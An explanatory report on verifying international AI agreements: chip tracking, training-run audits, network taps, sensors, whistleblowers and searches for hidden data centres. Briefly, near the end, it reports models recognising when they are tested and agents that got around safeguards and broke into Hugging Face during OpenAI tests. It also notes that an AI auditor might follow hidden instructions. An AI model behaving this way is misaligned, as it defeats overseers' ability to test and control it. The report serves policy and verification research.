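Suppose China declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and reports that it used them throughout March only to answer customers' questions. American inspectors could count the chips and confirm that they were running. They could not tell by looking whether the chips had trained a forbidden model, because training can use the same hardware and differs only in the code and data. The Chinese company could prove that the report was true by handing over its code, data and model weights, but this would give a rival its most valuable secrets. A treaty on training therefore needs a way to check declarations without revealing this information.

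Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing happen as described?
2. Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
3. Did the declared clusters do anything else?
4. Does the state have clusters it has not declared?

Finding hidden clusters mostly requires different methods, although tracking chips from the factory onward helps. The other questions can be answered at declared sites, and researchers have worked on them since at least 2023.

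### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one of the first detailed schemes. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) It works as follows:

1. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. The chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
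2. The developer keeps a record of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of this record.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a directory of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes. The developer must produce a training record that explains each one.
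4. The developer loads the record into a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them.
5. Programs in the trusted cluster check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up its compute. Only the results leave the room.

In step 4, let $W_{i+k}$ be the recorded weights after $k$ training steps from checkpoint $W_i$, and $W'_{i+k}$ the weights the inspector gets by repeating those steps. The record passes if

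$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error. An exact match is too much to ask for, because tiny variations in the hardware make two identical runs drift apart.

The random timing in step 1 stops a developer from swapping in compliant weights just before a copy is made. The hashes commit the developer to one version of events before it knows which parts the inspector will test. A developer that refuses to take part would look guilty, as a company does when it turns away its auditors.

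### How much random checks can catch

Inspectors do not need to repeat a whole training run, which would cost as much as the original. If a fraction $q$ of the segments in a record are false and the inspector tests $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 1 percent of segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. If the record has 10,000 segments of equal length, the inspector repeats 3 percent of the training. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, so 3 percent is towards the tolerable end of that range.

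The calculation assumes that there are many false segments and that the inspector recognises one when testing it. But a developer can cheat with very few. In a glueing attack, the developer joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one, so only the segment at the join is false. Checking 300 of 10,000 segments would find it 3 percent of the time. The defence is to run a less compute-intensive test on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

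An inspector can use the same reasoning to work out how many chips to examine. Here $q$ is the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, multiplied by the probability that a participating chip saved a copy during it. Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s uses some of them for a 30-day run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. At the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run needs about 3,800 of them. If each participating chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 percent of the participating chips will hold evidence. This makes $q$ about 3.6 percent, so examining about 62 chips a month gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

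Shavit extends this calculation to the whole world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP anywhere. That would take 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Those 10 million chips equal 30 million H100s, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A lower limit would require more inspectors, about 2,300 under the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in the MIRI and Miotti drafts.

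Forged records are a more serious problem than staffing. Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier method that lets a developer show that it trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool proof of learning. A treaty needs a stronger method, because a cheating developer knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data, in a verifiably random order, before training starts. Inspectors can also test whether the model has best memorised the data listed last in the training record.

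Reinforcement learning weakens the first defence. When a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way, so nobody can fix its order in advance. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, so this weakness matters more than it did in 2023.

Shavit's scheme also depends on each chip accurately recording its own activity. He accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to spot the damage. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues respond to such weaknesses by adding checks that do not rely on the chip.

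### Six layers of verification

Their plan has six layers, three of them technical and three based on people. Each could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The table shows how they assessed each layer in early 2025.

| Layer | Evidence | Who examines it | Readiness | How a violator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of code, data and models | The chip's own software, or the inspector's program on protected hardware | Some features exist but are probably insecure | Exploit a flaw or a hidden backdoor |
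| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Inspectors, using trusted computers | Devices and analysis both need development | Use connections that the taps miss |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Inspectors, using trusted computers | Simple sensors may do, but the analysis is unsolved | Hide a run within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Inspectors | Could start at short notice | Involve only a few loyal people |
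| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Inspectors | Could start at short notice | Prepare employees to lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Each state's own agencies | Already in use | Good counter-intelligence |

The on-chip layer gives the clearest view. It needs secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then issue a signed certificate for each job, stating for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip could also count the certificates it issues, so that the owner could not delete one unnoticed. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data to a program that both have examined, so that neither sees the other's data. An inspector could use it to test a secret model with secret questions.

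All this requires the inspecting state to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. A government could do far more than a student, particularly if its own companies design the chips. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips apart, scan them layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare them with the declared design. A software update might not repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

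Network taps record what an AI chip sends and receives, which avoids the need to trust the chip itself. Taps between individual chips would be the most informative, but terabytes pass between chips every second, through proprietary connections that would need redesigning. Taps between servers are easier to fit but capture less. Even there, a tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption makes this harder still, unless the owner shares the keys with the trusted computers.

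Analog sensors treat the chips as closed boxes and check whether the declared work accounts for their running time. In one version, the inspector calculates

$$h = \frac{C}{r \times u}$$

where $h$ is the number of chip-hours the declared work should have taken, $C$ its total compute, $r$ a chip's peak number of operations per hour and $u$ the fraction of that peak an efficient operator would reach. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner declares a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. At 50 percent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it should have taken about 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million are equivalent to 2,300 chips doing something else all month.

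But the owner may just be running the chips inefficiently. If they ran at 39 percent of their peak, the declared run accounts for every hour. Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency, and comparing the pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce. Neither would eliminate the uncertainty, and Meta saw training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when it trained Llama 3.

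Small errors matter a lot at a large site. If inspectors cannot account for 2 percent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the gap is 2,000 chips. At the useful speed assumed earlier for the MIRI cap, $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s each, those chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only to cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They argue that a lower threshold does not in itself weaken the monitoring of declared sites, because inspectors watch every chip individually. This may be true of on-chip records but is doubtful for sensors. Their fallback is to switch off any facility that inspectors still have doubts about, which is reliable but would stop a lot of lawful work.

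Both off-chip layers need a trusted cluster for the analysis. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers, while the host controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. This is awkward if the two countries use different chips. To repeat a run made on Huawei's chips, American inspectors might need Huawei chips of their own, which could contain a backdoor. An expert the team interviewed said that imitating Huawei's chips on other hardware would cost about 10,000 times as much.

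The layers based on people depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and these lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Suppose each participant in a violation has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. With 100 participants, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent, but with ten it is 18 percent. A government would therefore be much less likely to be reported if it chose a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

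A whistleblower also needs a safe way to talk, and internet channels are little use if the state has compromised their computer. Baker and colleagues would require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectors control. All visits would be the same length, so that a visit would not reveal who had reported something. Each employee could use a computer there, with its screen hidden from both sides' representatives, to check the part of the declaration that covers their own work. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to speak, but few engineers seem likely to report a secret military project if their families remain in the country.

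Interviews could expose people who do not intend to reveal anything, because a group has trouble keeping an invented story consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies need no cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. However, smaller states would have to trust what the United States or China told them. A treaty would also probably encourage stronger protection for model weights, which would make it harder for intelligence agencies to catch violators by hacking into their systems.

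### Why the layers are combined

Since every layer has a plausible way around it, the case for using several is that a violator must defeat them all. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that layer $i$ catches a violation of type $j$, and the layers fail independently, the probability of catching that type is

$$P_j = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})$$

Three layers that each catch a violation 60 percent of the time would together catch 94 percent. But a sensible violator will choose the type of violation with the lowest chance of detection, $P_j$. If all three layers watch for secret runs at declared sites and only one watches for hidden clusters, the violator will build a hidden cluster and face only a 60 percent risk of being caught. This is why Baker and colleagues want each layer to address all four questions.

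The layers also reinforce one another. A state that wanted to corrupt its chips would need people to find the flaws, alter the designs or open the machines, and any of them might reveal the plan. But the paper calls the layers only "largely independent". Network taps and analog sensors would both use trusted clusters, so one successful attack on those clusters could disable both layers. The true probability of detection would then be lower than the formula gives.

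More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six layers wrongly raised an alarm in 5 percent of months, there would be at least one false alarm in 26 percent of months, or about three months a year. Between the United States and China, that many accusations could destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages: ask for an explanation, investigate the specific problem, use more intrusive checks in one place, and only then demand that a cluster pause. An alarm from one layer can also be compared with what the others recorded.

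### Tracking chips from the factory

Random inspection of chips works only if inspectors know who has them. Shavit proposes recording each chip's serial number at the factory and tracking the chip through cutting, packaging and sale. If a chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible. A directory would list each chip's final owner and have to be updated whenever a chip changed hands or broke. Inspectors would confirm the entries during their random checks.

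This is feasible because the chip industry is concentrated. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. They think a state could not secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, though this would become easier if less advanced chips were enough.

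Tracking does little about chips already sold, and their number grows the longer governments wait. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could retroactively trace where many of these chips are and who owns them. Owners would have good reason to cooperate if undeclared chips later lost access to repairs or software, but a state building a secret reserve would not.

A cheaper approach is to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the signal but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot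 appear to be nearby unless someone has copied its secret key to a closer device. The method would help against smuggling, but it does not show what a chip is doing, and China would be unlikely to accept it if all the servers were American.

Licensed chips, as in the Compute Pause Button, would detect and prevent violations, but whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the owner's designated chips grant the licences while inspectors watch every request. The inspectors would learn of any large cluster still in use without gaining power over it.

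### Inspectors in place of missing technology

The technical layers will take years to develop, and a government might want an agreement sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as by letting inspectors into data centres. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip verification. The seven include *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

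Inspectors could check a declared site in several ways without seeing any code. They could examine seals on servers, look for unmetered power cables and backup generators, and collect recordings from tamper-evident cameras. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

More access creates more opportunities for spying. In nuclear inspections, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout. Shavit suggests that a company that still didn't want inspectors inside could send the selected servers to a neutral site with their storage removed. People who have to examine sensitive code could report only a few bits of information, such as a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues mention an idea from Harack's report, which is to physically isolate auditors who volunteer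 for it. An AI auditor might eventually be more practical, since its owners can erase its memory afterwards, but both sides would need to trust it not to miss things or follow hidden instructions.

These substitutes are easiest to accept when there are few sites. The MIRI draft's plan to move chips into monitored facilities would help by reducing the number of sites. Inspectors living nearby could visit ten large data centres every day, but they would have to rely on samples to check thousands of small clusters.

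### What has worked on real hardware

Parts of these schemes already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Britain's AI safety institute used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. An open-source tool also issues a limited kind of certificate linking a model to its code and data.

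Repeating part of a computation to check it has a more mixed record. In experiments in 2023, Choi and colleagues found that ordinary hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating in some training runs, but few others have tested these methods. Google trained the first Gemini model on infrastructure that gave fully repeatable results, so exact checks are possible on some large systems. For models in use, Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is possible on most hardware if the operator records the random seeds, repeats whole batches of requests and uses whole-number arithmetic.

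These demonstrations had willing participants. Under a treaty, the developer, the chip designer and the cloud company might all be helping one government deceive the inspectors, which security researchers rarely plan for. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. The main dedicated funding they identify was $4.1 million in 2024 for devices that would monitor chips from outside, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025. They recommend running pilot projects, then having the best available experts try to defeat the systems, and only then starting mass production.

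### Rules on safety tests and deployment

Some rules need only some of these checks. If a treaty capped the number of chips each state may own, inspectors would have to find undeclared clusters but could ignore what the declared ones were doing. Verifying that a company did something is also easier than verifying that it never did something else. A developer can prove that it ran a required test by producing one authentic record, but to prove that it did no banned training, it must account for all its large-scale computing.

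Suppose a treaty requires every frontier model to pass a test, before release, of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. The inspector must confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, which a fingerprint of the weights can show. The developer might also have written code that sends dangerous questions to a safer model, or trained the model to give safe answers to the test's wording. Keeping the questions secret in a trusted cluster would make this harder. But the UN panel warns that models can recognise when they are being tested, and if that happens, the result may be misleading even when it comes from the right model.

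Verification also cannot show that a test measures the right thing. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and leave to others the task of writing rules that reduce danger. The problem affects safety tests more than compute limits. Two governments can agree that a run used $10^{24}$ FLOP even if they disagree about whether that is dangerous. But if they disagree about what counts as meaningful help with a weapon, they will dispute a safety test's result even when both know the test was run honestly.

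Random checks on limits to deployment can miss rare failures. If a rule required developers to block requests for help with weapons, inspectors could re-run 300 randomly chosen conversations to confirm that the filter generally worked. But if the filter failed once in a million conversations, they would have a 0.03 percent chance of seeing a failure, and even one failure might be serious. Random checks can therefore establish that a company operates a safeguard, but inspectors would have to attack it themselves to find out whether it withstands attack.

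Inspectors would also need stored conversations. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. The main obstacle is privacy, because the conversations may contain medical records or state secrets, and some companies promise certain customers that they keep nothing. Large customers could hold their own data until an inspector asked for it, or companies could keep only a random sample for a few days. Either option would leave less evidence if a violation were discovered months later.

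A ban on any use of a particular model would be the hardest rule to check. A few chips can run a copy for a small group of hackers or weapons designers, and their power use would fall within the sensors' margin of error. Whistleblowers and interviews would probably fail too, because so few people would need to know about the copy. Baker and colleagues think only on-chip records and the strongest network taps might work, perhaps with the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. Wasil and colleagues cover only unauthorised development and leave unauthorised deployment to future research, suggesting hardware licences that detect forbidden code. Such controls would have to be in place before anyone copied the weights, because a model already in circulation can run on chips that no inspector monitors.

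## Finding data centres that were not declared

Inspectors can only check a data centre they know about, so a state might break a training limit by using chips it had never declared. In their 2026 paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding such chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as compute limits get lower.

### Three sub-problems and eight proposals

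They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives governments three tasks:

1. Prevent escape: stop monitored facilities from breaking the agreement.
2. Prevent uncontrolled acquisition: make sure every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
3. Detect hidden capacity: find the existing chips that nobody declared.

For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the available methods still work when a violation needs less compute. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible, because in the worst case governments could switch off a facility they had doubts about or halt production at the few firms that make AI chips. The third, finding undeclared data centres, gets harder because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

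They also sorted the measures in eight proposals by task, and concluded that the proposals pay most attention to monitored facilities. The evidence for this is mixed. Their list has 15 kinds of measure for preventing escape and only eight for detecting hidden capacity, but those numbers depend on how they grouped the measures. On average, a measure of either kind appears in just under four proposals. They count challenge inspections under preventing escape, although these can be used to examine a suspected secret site.

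Aguirre's plan and the Compute Pause Button paper contain none of the eight detection measures. *A Narrow Path* relies on satellites, aircraft and power records, and has no measures for whistleblowers or other human sources.

| Way of finding hidden sites | Proposals that include it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 6 of 8 | No cooperation |
| Aerial images | 5 | Access to airspace |
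| Power records | 5 | Help from electricity companies |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 | People who know and will talk |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 | Sources or access to staff |
| Cyber and signals intelligence | 2 | Technical access |
| Monitoring researchers' employment | 2 | Employment records |
| Ground sensors for vibration and noise | 1 | Sensors near a suspected site |

### Owners are easier to trace than buildings

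Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can learn from public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities it had catalogued housed only 15 percent of the chips.

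The paper calls these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure may be too low, because Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips in its figures for China. It cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for ten sites of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China.

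The 15 percent figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its catalogue covered about 44 percent of global AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. On 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November it published an estimate for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so researchers outside China can assess at least some large Chinese sites.

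This progress is weaker evidence that secret sites can be found. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports or other databases, then uses satellite images and permits to work out the details. A government looking for an undeclared site would often have to start without such a lead.

### Cooling equipment and power use

Satellite images can often show the equipment that cools a data centre, though not the chips inside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which becomes heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such a site needs rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, though the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row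 of towers beside a small building is unusual.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. One with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing outside distinguishes the site.

Cooling equipment also helps researchers estimate a site's size. Epoch AI counts the units and measures their fans to work out how much heat they can remove. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, this gave an estimate of 210.5 MW for one building, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Inspectors could use the same method to check whether a declared site has much more cooling than its declared chips need. The method can fail at sites like Amazon's, where standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

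The evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four sites are also very few. If the classifier recognises a small site with probability $p$, the chance that it misses all four is

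$$(1 - p)^4$$

which is about 6 percent even when $p$ is one half. The result is therefore weak evidence that small sites are invisible. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Others are less optimistic about satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to show which ones are used for AI. The 10 MW limit is probably more realistic for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. It is still well below the average capacity of about 40 MW that Guidi, Dominici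 and colleagues (2026) found among 403 American hyperscale sites in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*.

Electricity records are a second clue, because data centres draw power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At around 0.1 MW, a data centre's power use also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses.

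Comparing power records with images would shorten the list of suspected sites, but false alarms would remain a problem. Suppose a search covers a million buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, even if there were only one secret site.

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size of this effect very uncertain, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

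### What a low cap would require

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach various compute caps, assuming $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s per chip, the same rate assumed earlier for the MIRI draft.

| Cap | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
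| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |

A site with 1,000 chips is only a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect, but it could complete a run above the MIRI draft's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in a month. It would need only 12 days if it used 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. A site with 10,000 chips might be visible, but it could finish such a run within a week of starting work. Inspectors would have to find it during construction, when satellite images can show cleared land, new roofs and cooling equipment being installed over several months.

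A site just below the 10,000-chip limit could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year. Satellites alone therefore could not reliably enforce a cap much below $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is a hundred times the MIRI figure. They would be much more useful for enforcing the $10^{27}$ FLOP bans in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, because a site of that size would take about eight years to exceed that limit. But those bans would permit a model as large as Grok 4.

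Governments could not rely on a high cap for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take $10^{24}$ in a little over four years. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. If smaller sites improve at the same rate, a 10 MW site will hold the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s in two years.

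The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters is about 1/600 of the satellite limit. For clusters between these sizes, inspectors would depend mainly on owners' declarations, commercial records and informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using customs data to track important components, and Baker and colleagues note that suppliers of other specialised equipment may know where it went. *Article X* of the MIRI draft's web version, on the If Anyone Builds It site, extends whistleblower protection to suppliers and contractors who report undeclared data centres.

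Koopmanschap and Barten expect informants to become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people work at each one. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and chip custody records could still work if a developer divided a project among small clusters. Both views can be right, because a single small site needs few staff, but a project that uses dozens of them needs many people to run it and many purchases to equip it.

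### Why new chips matter more over time

If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, governments only have to find hidden capacity once, when the agreement begins. The longer they wait to begin the agreement, the larger this task becomes. According to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

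Suppose an agreement begins when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which one million are missing. If production continues at the same rate and inspectors track every new chip, the total will be about 215 million after two years, and the missing million will be less than half a percent of it, down from 5 percent. If governments instead wait two years to begin the agreement and can't find 5 percent of the chips then, nearly 11 million will be missing.

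Tracking new chips would therefore make it much harder for a secret project to keep pace with the rest of the world. It would be less effective at protecting a low cap, because the million missing chips could still form a thousand clusters of 1,000, each able to exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP in a month. Under a halt, factories would probably make fewer chips, so the missing chips' share of the total would shrink more slowly.

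If a state made simpler chips in secret, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. If developers could use those for forbidden training, tracking AI chips would miss some of that training, and more of it as the compute cap was lowered.

They do not conclude that researchers should focus on detection, since progress on the other two tasks may be easier. Tracking new chips seems the better first investment for a government with a limited budget, because every month of delay adds to the number of chips that someone will later have to find.

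### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections, but the inspections focused on nuclear material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly.

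In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a Model Additional Protocol to make undeclared nuclear work easier to find. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force, but adoption is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

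An AI agreement could similarly require declarations about the supply chain as well as the data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment and inspecting declared sites for undeclared chips. The case of Tuwaitha shows that such inspections are a sensible precaution. Environmental sampling would be harder to copy, because computing leaves no trace in a building comparable to the uranium particles that can reveal enrichment years later.

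Searches for undeclared data centres might be easier to staff than other AI verification work. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million (Uppsala University, 2026). Auditing training code requires people with those engineers' skills, but searching for hidden sites mostly requires analysts who can read satellite images, trade records and building plans.

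Access would be a bigger problem. Inspectors had unusual powers in Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war, and neither the United States nor China would accept such terms. Even the MIRI paper's draft gives both a veto. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

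North Korea's nuclear programme shows why the response to a discovery matters. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in early 1993, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Governments had more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test in 2006, and failed to prevent it. If they found a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips that had just begun a training run, they would have about three days before the run passed $10^{24}$ FLOP.

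## The call for a United Nations institution for frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre asked UN members to explore creating an institution for AI. Leaders from 20 countries supported the idea, but the United States and China were not among them. A government that discovers a hidden data centre needs to take its evidence to a body that other governments trust to judge it, and the proposed institution might fill that role.

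### What the leaders asked for

The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page and makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
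3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders address their first demand to companies, but a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Governments would have to pass laws, which the leaders do not ask for in the text. Testing before deployment would also miss part of the problem that prompted the call. The leaders refer to AI systems that got around safeguards and entered real networks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests. A rule aimed at such incidents would have to cover how developers run their tests as well as what the tests find.

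The phrase "enable verification" is ambiguous. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would verify compliance, which suggests inspectors. But the wording would also fit an office that approves testing methods and leaves the checking to national institutes. The signatories may have chosen it because it allows both readings. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the call is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. It also doesn't ask anyone to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

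The signatories come from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Some press reports counted 21 or 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one signature belongs to the president of the European Commission. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either. This means that none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which can veto enforcement, signed.

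Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI risks cross borders, so safeguards require cooperation. The second demand may be the most valuable for a country that uses frontier models but does not build them, because meeting it would give the country access to evaluations it could not carry out alone.

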